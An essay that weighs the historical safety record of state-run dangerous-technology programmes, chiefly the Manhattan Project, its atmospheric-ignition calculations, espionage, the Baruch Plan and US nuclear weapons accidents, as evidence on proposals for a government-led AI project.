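# Have national-security programmes reduced catastrophic risk? The historical record and the case for securitised AI development

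## The question and how a safety record can be judged

Governments have often put dangerous technologies under military or intelligence control, and one argument for doing so is that it makes the technologies safer. A state can guard a laboratory against foreign spies, pay for precautions that no company would fund, and give a single chain of command the power to halt the work. But states have also used that control to build weapons hastily and in secret. Since the Second World War the United States, the Soviet Union and others have run such programmes in nuclear weapons, naval reactors, biological weapons and computer espionage, and enough of the files are open to judge, at least in part, whether state control made these technologies safer.

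People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach advanced AI first, and in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In *The Project*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner argues for a government project on safety grounds. He says private companies can neither secure the most powerful systems against theft nor resist the competitive pressure to skimp on safety, so the government has to keep the technology out of rivals' hands and under human control. The fear of theft is widespread, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

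### Terms

A national-security programme is technology work led, funded or controlled by military or intelligence bodies, or by agencies serving them, to protect a state. The definition must include these agencies because civilian ones have made America's nuclear weapons since 1947. Securitised AI development means building advanced AI inside the national-security state or under its direction.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the political science concept of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it. An issue is securitised when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something valued, usually the state, and the relevant audience accepts this. Measures outside normal politics then become acceptable, such as mass surveillance, suspended rights or war.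 If the audience does not accept the declaration, it remains only an attempt, which the theorists call a securitising move. An issue's place on the security agenda therefore depends on persuasion as well as on the size of the danger. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, but societies accept road deaths as normal, while governments have used the threat of terrorism to justify wars and surveillance since 2001.

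In national securitisation, the thing to be protected is the nation. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the idea of macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, though not necessarily all of humanity. In the Cold War, one of the article's examples, each side was defending a camp and an ideology. For catastrophic risk, the relevant sense is the widest one, in which humanity as a whole is to be protected. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, points to a practical difference between national and global securitisation. A government can usually meet a national threat alone or with allies, using emergency powers already in its laws. A threat to the whole world tends to require cooperation between states, including rivals, and declaring a global emergency gives hardly any official new powers.

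Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that kills very many people or cripples societies. Existential safety is narrower and means protection against human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Hobson and Corry (2023) take as their starting point in *Existential security*. A nuclear war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe on any definition, but humanity might still recover from it. Hobson and Corry also warn that a government that claims to protect "humanity" may be pursuing the interests of one dominant power.

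### Safe for whom, and from what

Advocates of state control tend to treat three aims as one: protecting a nation from its rivals, preventing accidents with a technology, and protecting humanity. A programme can achieve one of these and fail badly at another. A missile force may never detonate a warhead by accident and still be able to destroy a country deliberately within an hour. A secret factory may keep its designs from foreign spies while polluting a nearby river.

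Successfully protecting a nation can even make humanity less safe. When one state arms to defend itself, its rivals cannot tell whether it means to defend or to attack, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less secure. International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and Critical Legal Thinking describes it as a classic case of unforeseen consequences.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, treats the security of nations and the survival of humanity as distinct but often intertwined, since no nation's security would outlast the collapse of civilisation. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that the national-security frame could make threats to humanity worse, and later built a theory of why states fail to protect humanity. Both arguments concern general tendencies, so a particular programme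 may have reduced or worsened those threats.

Hobson and Corry's distinction between threats and risks helps explain why the aims diverge. A threat, such as a hostile army, looms and has a direct cause, whereas a risk, such as a corroding valve, lies in the conditions that make some future harm possible. Security agencies developed to deal with threats, and it is at least plausible that people trained to watch for threats will pay less attention to risks.

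### Questions for every programme

Judging a programme's safety record requires knowing which danger its founders wanted to reduce and which dangers it created. The founders usually wanted to reduce the danger from a rival, and success against a rival is no evidence about accidents. An assessment measures only the benefits if it leaves out the dangers the programme created, such as new weapons, radioactive waste, leaked designs and the programmes that rivals start in response.

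One test of a safety record is whether the people responsible for safety could change or stop the work. An organisation chart is poor evidence of this. Better evidence is whether the schedule changed when a safety officer objected. Another test is whether secrecy kept the technology from rivals or hid errors. It can do both, so the useful facts are how long the secret held and how long faults went unrepaired because the people who could have fixed them did not know about them.

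One question is whether the work slowed when its original reason vanished, since a programme that exists to meet a danger ought to shrink when the danger does. This matters for any plan that counts on racing first and slowing down later. The last and hardest question is what would probably have happened without the programme (the counterfactual). Nobody can say that a programme reduced risk without at least a rough answer to it.

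### What survival proves

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Defenders of the nuclear establishment can fairly cite this as a success, but it is weaker evidence for their case than it seems.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is the same, *p*, every year. The chance of 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^81. The usual statistical convention is to reject any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.036, so the record is compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual risk of up to about 3.6%. A constant risk of 1% a year would still give a 44% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war.

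| Constant annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

These figures all but rule out a risk of 10% a year, but they barely help to distinguish between the top two rows. A record of 81 years without a nuclear war is only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%. Yet for a child born today, who might live about 85 years, the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime is about one in twelve at the lower rate and better than even at the higher one.

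A low annual risk also affects political choices. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a 2026 journal article on the history of the bomb, argues that each generation can find nuclear deterrence worth the risk for itself, because living citizens get most of the benefits while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. The next generation can reason the same way, and this could continue until a nuclear war occurs.

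Constant risk is a simplification. Hellman assumes it in the chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* but concedes that the real risk has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence, though it took up 0.13% of the time. If risk is concentrated in crises, each crisis should count as a trial, rather than each year, and there have been few crises. Three crises, each with a one-in-four chance of ending in war, would all pass without war 42% of the time, which is almost the same as the chance of avoiding war for 81 years at a constant annual risk of 1%.

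Near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not, supply some of the missing information. Hellman uses Concorde as an example. Until July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, and on paper it was the safest aircraft in service. Then a tyre hit debris and burst, rupturing a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concordes had made so few flights that this one crash gave the type the worst record of any airliner. But Concorde tyres had already been failing at between ten and a hundred times the rate of tyres on slower jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone counting how often a failed tyre had pierced a tank could have seen the danger before anyone died.

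Applying the method to nuclear war takes much more guesswork. In 1962 American destroyers attacked a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain reportedly ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the crew would have fired, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is a reasonable guess in the absence of better evidence.

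In *An existential discussion* (2021), Hellman and Cerf disagree about whether it helps to put a number on the risk of nuclear war. Hellman estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war at roughly 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. Hellman considers 10% a year too high because the war would very probably have happened by now. At 0.1% a year, deterrence could be expected to last about a thousand years. Hellman considers this too low because he would expect some ten crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones in that time, and doesn't believe luck would hold through them all. Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, answers that people can twist estimates to support any conclusion, and that the near misses are alarming enough without them. Cerf is right to distrust the 1% as a finding, because its lower limit rests on one person's feel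 for crises. The upper limit is better supported, and it is the part that matters for judging a safety record because it indicates how high the risk could have been even though no war occurred.

Near misses are also ambiguous. When a bomb falls from an aircraft and does not explode, critics can cite the accident as evidence of danger, while defenders can cite it as evidence that a safety device worked, and both may be right. To judge how close the bomb came to exploding, we need to know which safeguards failed, how many were left, and whether those would have worked.

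### Survivors, secrets and comparisons

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a practice only by the cases that survived it. With existential risk it takes an extreme form, because the worst failures would leave nobody to study them. Any historian looking back on a gamble with human extinction will find that humanity survived, however reckless the gamble was. Most nuclear wars would probably leave some historians alive, so the bias is weaker for nuclear weapons, though still present.

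Scholarship has a milder version of the problem. Vuori notes that research on securitisation has leaned towards successful attempts. Failed attempts would be at least as useful for a safety comparison, since they include technologies that somebody wanted to hand to the security agencies but that stayed in civilian hands.

Secrecy distorts the picture further. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons that they could use against the invaders. That fact became public in 1992, and the story of the submarine captain's order came out in 2002, so a scholar who had read every open document in 1985 would have underrated the danger. Hellman wants governments to declassify more of their war games for the same reason. He found that several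 of the known ones escalated in ways nobody intended. Secrecy can also hide successes, such as a sabotage plot that guards foiled, and officials sometimes defend a programme by alluding to them. Such claims may be true, but outsiders cannot check them, so they deserve less weight than documented failures or successes.

The verdict on a safety record can also depend on what the record is compared with. The wartime atomic bomb project seems to have reduced the danger if Germany would otherwise have built the bomb first, but to have created it if nobody would otherwise have built one for another ten years. Similarly, comparing a state AI project with a reckless commercial race will give a different answer from comparing it with regulated companies or an international agreement. The fairest comparison is with whatever was most likely to happen otherwise, judged by what decision-makers could have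 known at the time, though even that is contestable. Comparisons within one country and one technology, such as between two branches of the same nuclear establishment with different rules and accident rates, are easier to trust because they hold more things constant.

### Which programmes can serve as evidence

Few programmes make suitable test cases, because the technology must be capable of killing very many people or crippling societies, a security body must have led, funded or controlled the work, and enough of the documents must be open for outsiders to see what went wrong. The Manhattan Project and the arsenals that followed it easily meet these conditions. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* treats the making of the bomb as a reference case for any technology that transforms human affairs. Biological weapons add a technology that can spread beyond its users' control.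 The US National Security Agency's work on software flaws and encryption adds one that, like an AI model, consists of information a thief can copy. US national-security control of AI itself provides the most direct evidence, but it is the most recent case and most of its consequences are still to come.

The set of cases has to include some that favour the claim, or the selection would decide the answer in advance. Two such cases are the US Navy's nuclear reactors, which advocates of strict state control often cite as a model, and the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. Half a dozen programmes that differ in technology, decade and purpose are still too few to yield a failure rate. They are better suited to showing how things went right or wrong, in particular who saw a danger, whether that person had the power to act, and what the organisation did next.

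Most of the records are American because the American archives are open. Soviet programmes are known mainly through defectors, documents that surfaced after 1991 and accidents too large to conceal, and very little is known about China's. This skews any comparison between countries, since a government that publishes its accidents will look more accident-prone than one that hides them. It also limits how far the American findings apply to other countries. The United States has had a Congress that could hold hearings, courts, and a press willing to print leaks, and a security establishment without those checks may well have done worse.

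## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, with Britain as a junior partner. The US Army ran it. It cost about $1.8 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Many of the scientists who pressed for it saw it as a safety measure, because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first and that nobody could deter him from using it.

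### The race with Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which releases energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) credits him with predicting that such a reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, and that the best answer was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. They wanted production to start quickly even if nobody intended to use the bomb in an attack.

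Germany had a head start. Its war office had a secret fission project by the spring of 1939, and in April 1942 its physicists built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did the same, according to GovAI. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against an industrial effort. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and labour. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, published by Inside Science, likewise attributes the decision largely to logistics.

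The United States committed to the bomb on a large scale three months later, in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. It had spent only about $15 million on the bomb in the previous three years, so it spent more than 99% of the money after Germany had dropped out of the race.

The Allies did not know this, and they did little to find out. GovAI finds the lack of spying puzzling, since the Allies went to great lengths to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied German reactor research. The United States did not send agents ahead of its troops to look for German laboratories until after the D-Day landings of June 1944. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb to deter.

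Work on the bomb continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The war with Japan was still going on, and officials hoped the bomb would end it without an invasion, which many expected to kill far more people than the bomb would. Some also wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the settlement with Japan and to impress it in Europe. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion the project had cost. These were all reasons to use the bomb, whereas Frisch and Peierls had asked for a deterrent. The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico ten weeks after the German surrender. The date was chosen largely because President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked when he negotiated with Stalin at the Potsdam Conference.

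### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He resigned after a British colleague told him in the autumn of 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, and was the only scientist to leave for that reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he explained his decision to the others, although he later said that everyone at Los Alamos had access to the information that had changed his mind.

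In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb's political consequences. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of an international agreement. It proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place instead. The committee advising Truman on the bomb asked a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, to examine the idea of a demonstration. They reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. All four were leading figures in the project, and no outsider examined their reasoning.

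Szilard tried again on 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. He and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman to tell Japan the full surrender terms and give it a chance to accept them before using the bomb, and to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. Officials who opposed the petition made sure Truman never saw it. According to GovAI, its main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories.

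Teller, a physicist who later helped develop the hydrogen bomb, suggested that using the atomic bomb once would show people how terrible it was and make a later nuclear war less likely. Most of his colleagues who considered the question feared that it would set a precedent. GovAI thinks both effects were probably real and that nobody can say which was larger. That uncertainty was a good reason to hear the argument out, but Roosevelt had ruled years earlier that the scientists would have no part in policy, and his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told them not to discuss it. The project did badly by the standard of whether an objection could change the schedule. Its critics could resign, sign petitions or write reports, but none of them delayed the work.

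### Was there a race at all?

These dates support the harsh verdict that the race was largely imaginary. The argument is that no other power had a serious bomb programme during the war: Germany had given up, Japan never got far, and the Soviet effort was tiny. The United States would probably not have launched a crash programme if eminent scientists had not called for one and then staffed it. In peacetime it would have been hard to justify spending 0.4% of national income on an unproven weapon, so without the wartime scare the bomb might have arrived as much as a decade later. By then Stalin, who died in March 1953, would have been gone, and an agreement to control the weapon might have been easier to reach. On this view, well-meaning people brought forward the danger of nuclear weapons in response to a threat that did not exist. Einstein came close to agreeing when he said after the war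 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

The reply is that he could not have known. GovAI judges that racing was reasonable on the evidence of the time, and that the German threat was serious even in hindsight. Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. German scientists understood by July 1940 that plutonium might be usable in a weapon. Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading physicist, recognised after the war that the physicists could have used their 1942 reactor result to ask for much more money, but they never did. If a few people had decided differently, the race that the Allies feared could have happened. Those who call the race imaginary mostly concede that the scientists were arguably right to join the effort in 1939 or 1941.

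The reply works for the early years of the war, but it excuses too much if applied to the whole of it. It was hard to know what Germany was doing, but the Allies barely tried to find out, even though a well-placed informant would have cost almost nothing compared with a $1.8 billion programme. Before 1942, better intelligence would probably have sped up the American programme by showing that the German one was active. GovAI also thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own effort if they had learned how much the Americans were spending in 1942. After the German decision, though, the lack of information could only lead the Allies to overestimate the threat. In 1943 some of the project's foremost scientists were so worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material that they began theoretical work on a similar weapon. They dropped it when further analysis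 suggested that Germany was unlikely to try this.

The claim that the bomb would have come ten years later without it is the weakest part of the case against the project. Fission was public knowledge, British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Cold War would have given several governments a motive to build one. A delay of a few years is plausible, but whether governments would have used that time to reach an agreement is a guess. In the late 1950s Americans also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles, which at least suggests that the wartime mistake was not an isolated one.

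### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The project also had to consider whether an atomic bomb could cause human extinction. In the summer of 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (2024), Teller alarmed a meeting of physicists in Berkeley by suggesting that the bomb's heat might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. That energy might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to lead Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

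Whether such a fire could spread depends on two rates. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires enormous heat. The rate at which fusion adds energy is proportional to

*n* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *σ* is the size of the target each presents for fusion. The brackets mean an average over all the pairs, and *Q* is the energy one fusion releases. The hot air also loses energy. The nuclei heat the electrons around them, the electrons give off radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it. A fire can sustain itself only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature.

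Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked through this comparison in the Los Alamos report LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, every collision between two nuclei led to fusion, and every fusion released as much energy as the most productive of the likely reactions. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only a few times larger. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that point. In a fireball large enough to matter, the radiation would also draw extra energy from the hot electrons on its way out, which would help to stop the reaction. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading reaction, but they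 acknowledged a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and called further work highly desirable.

Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the public a simpler argument based on the temperatures a real bomb produces. The air or water around one reaches about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in stars the relevant reactions take millions or billions of years, and stars stay hot only because their radiation takes so long to escape. In a small volume of hot water, energy losses would exceed gains by a factor of at least 10^26, even at the temperature of a star's centre. This margin is much larger than the one in LA-602 because Bethe considered bombs that people could build, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered any temperature. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence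 Livermore weapons laboratory, confirmed the answer in 1979, calculating that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

The physicists therefore got the answer right. It is harder to say how well they had established it by July 1945, because LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the conclusions in July had required extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress how much certainty had grown.

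### Three in a million

In many accounts of Trinity, Compton agreed to go ahead only because the chance of destroying the world was below some tiny limit. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton approves the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives a limit of three in one million, which Compton set in advance. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg puts the odds at three in ten million. The largest figure is ten times the smallest, and the accounts disagree on whether the number was the result of a calculation or a condition for going ahead.

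Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Another reason to doubt the figure is that the method in LA-602 yields a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. Any meaningful probability would have had to be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked a reaction, and nobody is known to have estimated that at the time.

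The few people who checked the work were all on the project. By Bethe's account, about eight physicists heard Teller's suggestion. Bethe did the first calculation, and Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, who did a more careful one. GovAI credits the group with taking the danger seriously, but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that everyone involved wanted the bomb to work. It suggests that a separate team could have worked on the problem from scratch, and that another could have been assigned to argue against the test. Both would have been possible without breaking secrecy.

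Compton, Oppenheimer, Groves or the president could have halted the test. No known document shows that anyone raised the risk of igniting the atmosphere with Truman or another elected official. In Germany, the question did reach Hitler. Speer recalled that Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about it. The subject also became a joke at Los Alamos. Before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The flash lasted longer than the science administrator James Conant expected, and for an instant he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

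Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics and an outsider to the project, did object before the next American tests, in the Pacific in 1946, one of which was to be under water. He warned that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak from outside, and that the public might turn against science if it found out. Someone forwarded the warning to Groves, but whether it changed anything is unclear.

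The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows what a mistake by the same laboratory could do. Los Alamos expected this hydrogen bomb to release the energy of 5 to 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, more than a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, because part of the fuel that the designers had assumed would contribute nothing added a great deal of energy. Fallout spread much further than planned and sickened people on inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

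GovAI concludes that nobody in the 1940s could have put the chance of a serious error below 1%, since the physicists of 1954 had more time and better data and still got it wrong. This is persuasive as a criticism of the process but needs qualifying as a guide to the danger at Trinity, because an error of a factor of three would have made no difference to a margin as wide as Bethe's. However, the Bravo designers went wrong by dismissing a reaction that turned out to matter, rather than in their arithmetic, and no safety margin protects against a process that the calculation leaves out. Bethe had evidence against such an omission that the Bravo designers lacked, since any reaction that burned easily would have burned in the stars.

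### Secrets and spies

Secrecy began with the scientists themselves. From early 1939 Szilard pressed other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and its papers that spring showed that a chain reaction was possible. Fermi also wanted to publish, but he gave way when Szilard and Teller outvoted him. One result he withheld concerned a reactor material that the Germans had measured wrongly. They never corrected the mistake, which left them dependent on a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. This may be the clearest success of the scientists' self-censorship, but the evidence is mixed because Soviet physicists published the correct measurement in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

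Omissions from published work also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists saw that the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from American journals, and guessed why. In August 1945 Groves released an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, to establish what scientists could and could not discuss. He then had a sensitive sentence removed from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

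Secrecy failed to stop spies inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave Moscow detailed accounts of the work at Los Alamos, as did the American physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. John Cairncross, a British official, had sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study as early as September 1941, around the time American scientists were learning of it. One Soviet estimate put the total material obtained at 10,000 typed pages. The spies were rarely motivated by money. Recruiters had more success appealing to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was then an ally. Estimates usually say that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

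The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the surprise to a belief that Soviet industry was too primitive and Soviet uranium too poor. Groves compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to a car, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The programme had kept its work secret from Germany, which was no longer competing, but the Soviet Union had obtained it before starting its own bomb effort in earnest.

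A project that races ahead to gain time for safety work later needs its lead to last. GovAI estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and expects that an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would do no better. It concludes that safety research has to go on alongside the main work, because the leader may never get the pause it is counting on.

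### The attempt at international control

Some scientists had wanted to prevent an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling the bomb. GovAI says that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr only thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, who mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. International control gained a much larger following after Hiroshima. *Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World*, a 2025 University of Chicago thesis, shows that some of the scientists who campaigned for it wanted a world government, while others wanted a narrower agreement on atomic energy.

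The narrower idea became American policy in 1946. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, including Oppenheimer, for a plan. The experts concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. Their report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still operate power stations and do peaceful research, under licence.

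Under the plan, countries would first gradually share information about their materials and facilities, then hand over their mines and plants. The Authority would spread these among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs at the end, and the plan set no date by which it had to stop making them. The plan also relied on treating the uranium supplied to power stations so that it could not be used in weapons, which turned out to be technically impossible.

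Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority but returned mining and refining to private companies, and he toughened the political terms. The plan would now begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States offered nothing comparable. The Authority would take over dangerous plants and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape it. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that Moscow had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

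The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a proposal that reversed the order of Baruch's plan by putting disarmament first. All countries would ban the bomb at once and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, this meant immediate American disarmament without a serious means of detecting violations. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a veto.

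One explanation, which Sears shares, is that national-security thinking caused the plan to fail. Much evidence supports this. The military opposed international control, and Groves held that the country could give up the bomb only once there was an enforceable ban on war. Many officials thought the monopoly gave them bargaining power and expected to win any arms race. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was continuing the negotiations mainly for propaganda. During the years of monopoly, some influential people even favoured threatening or fighting a war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, including several American generals and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

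The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any version. He committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, would not allow foreign inspectors into the country and believed he could catch up. The Soviet delegates also wanted to make propaganda and to gather information about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

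Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking in Washington would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to aim a surprise attack, and would have opened up a closed Soviet society whose rulers feared exposure. Whatever the order of the plan's stages, one side would have been vulnerable before the other. The result might have changed only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had already been equal in strength.

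Given the strong evidence about Stalin, the American terms probably did not decide the outcome. But Washington never offered a deal that required early concessions of its own, so nobody found out whether he would have accepted one. The Manhattan Project was part of the reason Stalin was so hard to persuade. His spies had told him that his allies were secretly building the bomb and buying up the world's uranium, and Hiroshima convinced him that he needed a bomb too. The world went from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

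## Accidents, false alarms and safety devices in the US nuclear arsenal

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never explode or launch otherwise. These demands conflict because most things that make an accidental explosion less likely also make an intended one slower or less certain. A lock can jam, a code can go missing, and a bomb stored in two parts takes time to assemble. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. American officials use the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

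Early bombs were fairly easy to keep safe because the plutonium or uranium core travelled in a separate capsule, and without it there could be no nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the weapons laboratories began sealing the core inside the bomb so that it was ready to use immediately. The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show how officials saw the change. The Joint Chiefs wrote in 1958 that safety controls had made the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and a military briefer told President Eisenhower that the probability approached zero. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the civilian agency that made the weapons, warned that a crash could still set off a bomb's conventional explosives and scatter plutonium. A 1959 study by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of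 the weapons, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Its author thought that useful weapons could never be absolutely safe, and feared that other countries might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

### The accident record

The Department of Defense's official list, *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, describes 32 accidents, most of them involving aircraft. Bombs burned on runways, fell through bomb-bay doors and sank in the sea, and some of those that sank were never found. The conventional explosives went off in at least ten accidents. Two accidents spread radioactive material widely, but none of the 32 produced even a partial nuclear explosion.

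The lack of nuclear explosions in the early accidents is weak evidence of how well the safety devices worked. In 14 of the 19 accidents of the 1950s, the nuclear core was either absent or stored apart from the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The dates of the accidents are more informative, since 31 of the 32 had happened by the spring of 1968, the year the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

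The official list of accidents is probably incomplete. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) trace its growth from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and 32 in 1980. The 1980 list omitted four failed launches of Thor missiles in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon had told the press about at least two of them at the time. The count also depends on how an accident is defined. In 1966 a warhead separated from a Navy missile in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon listed this as an accident in 1968 and later downgraded it to a "significant incident". The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, though many of the incidents were presumably minor.

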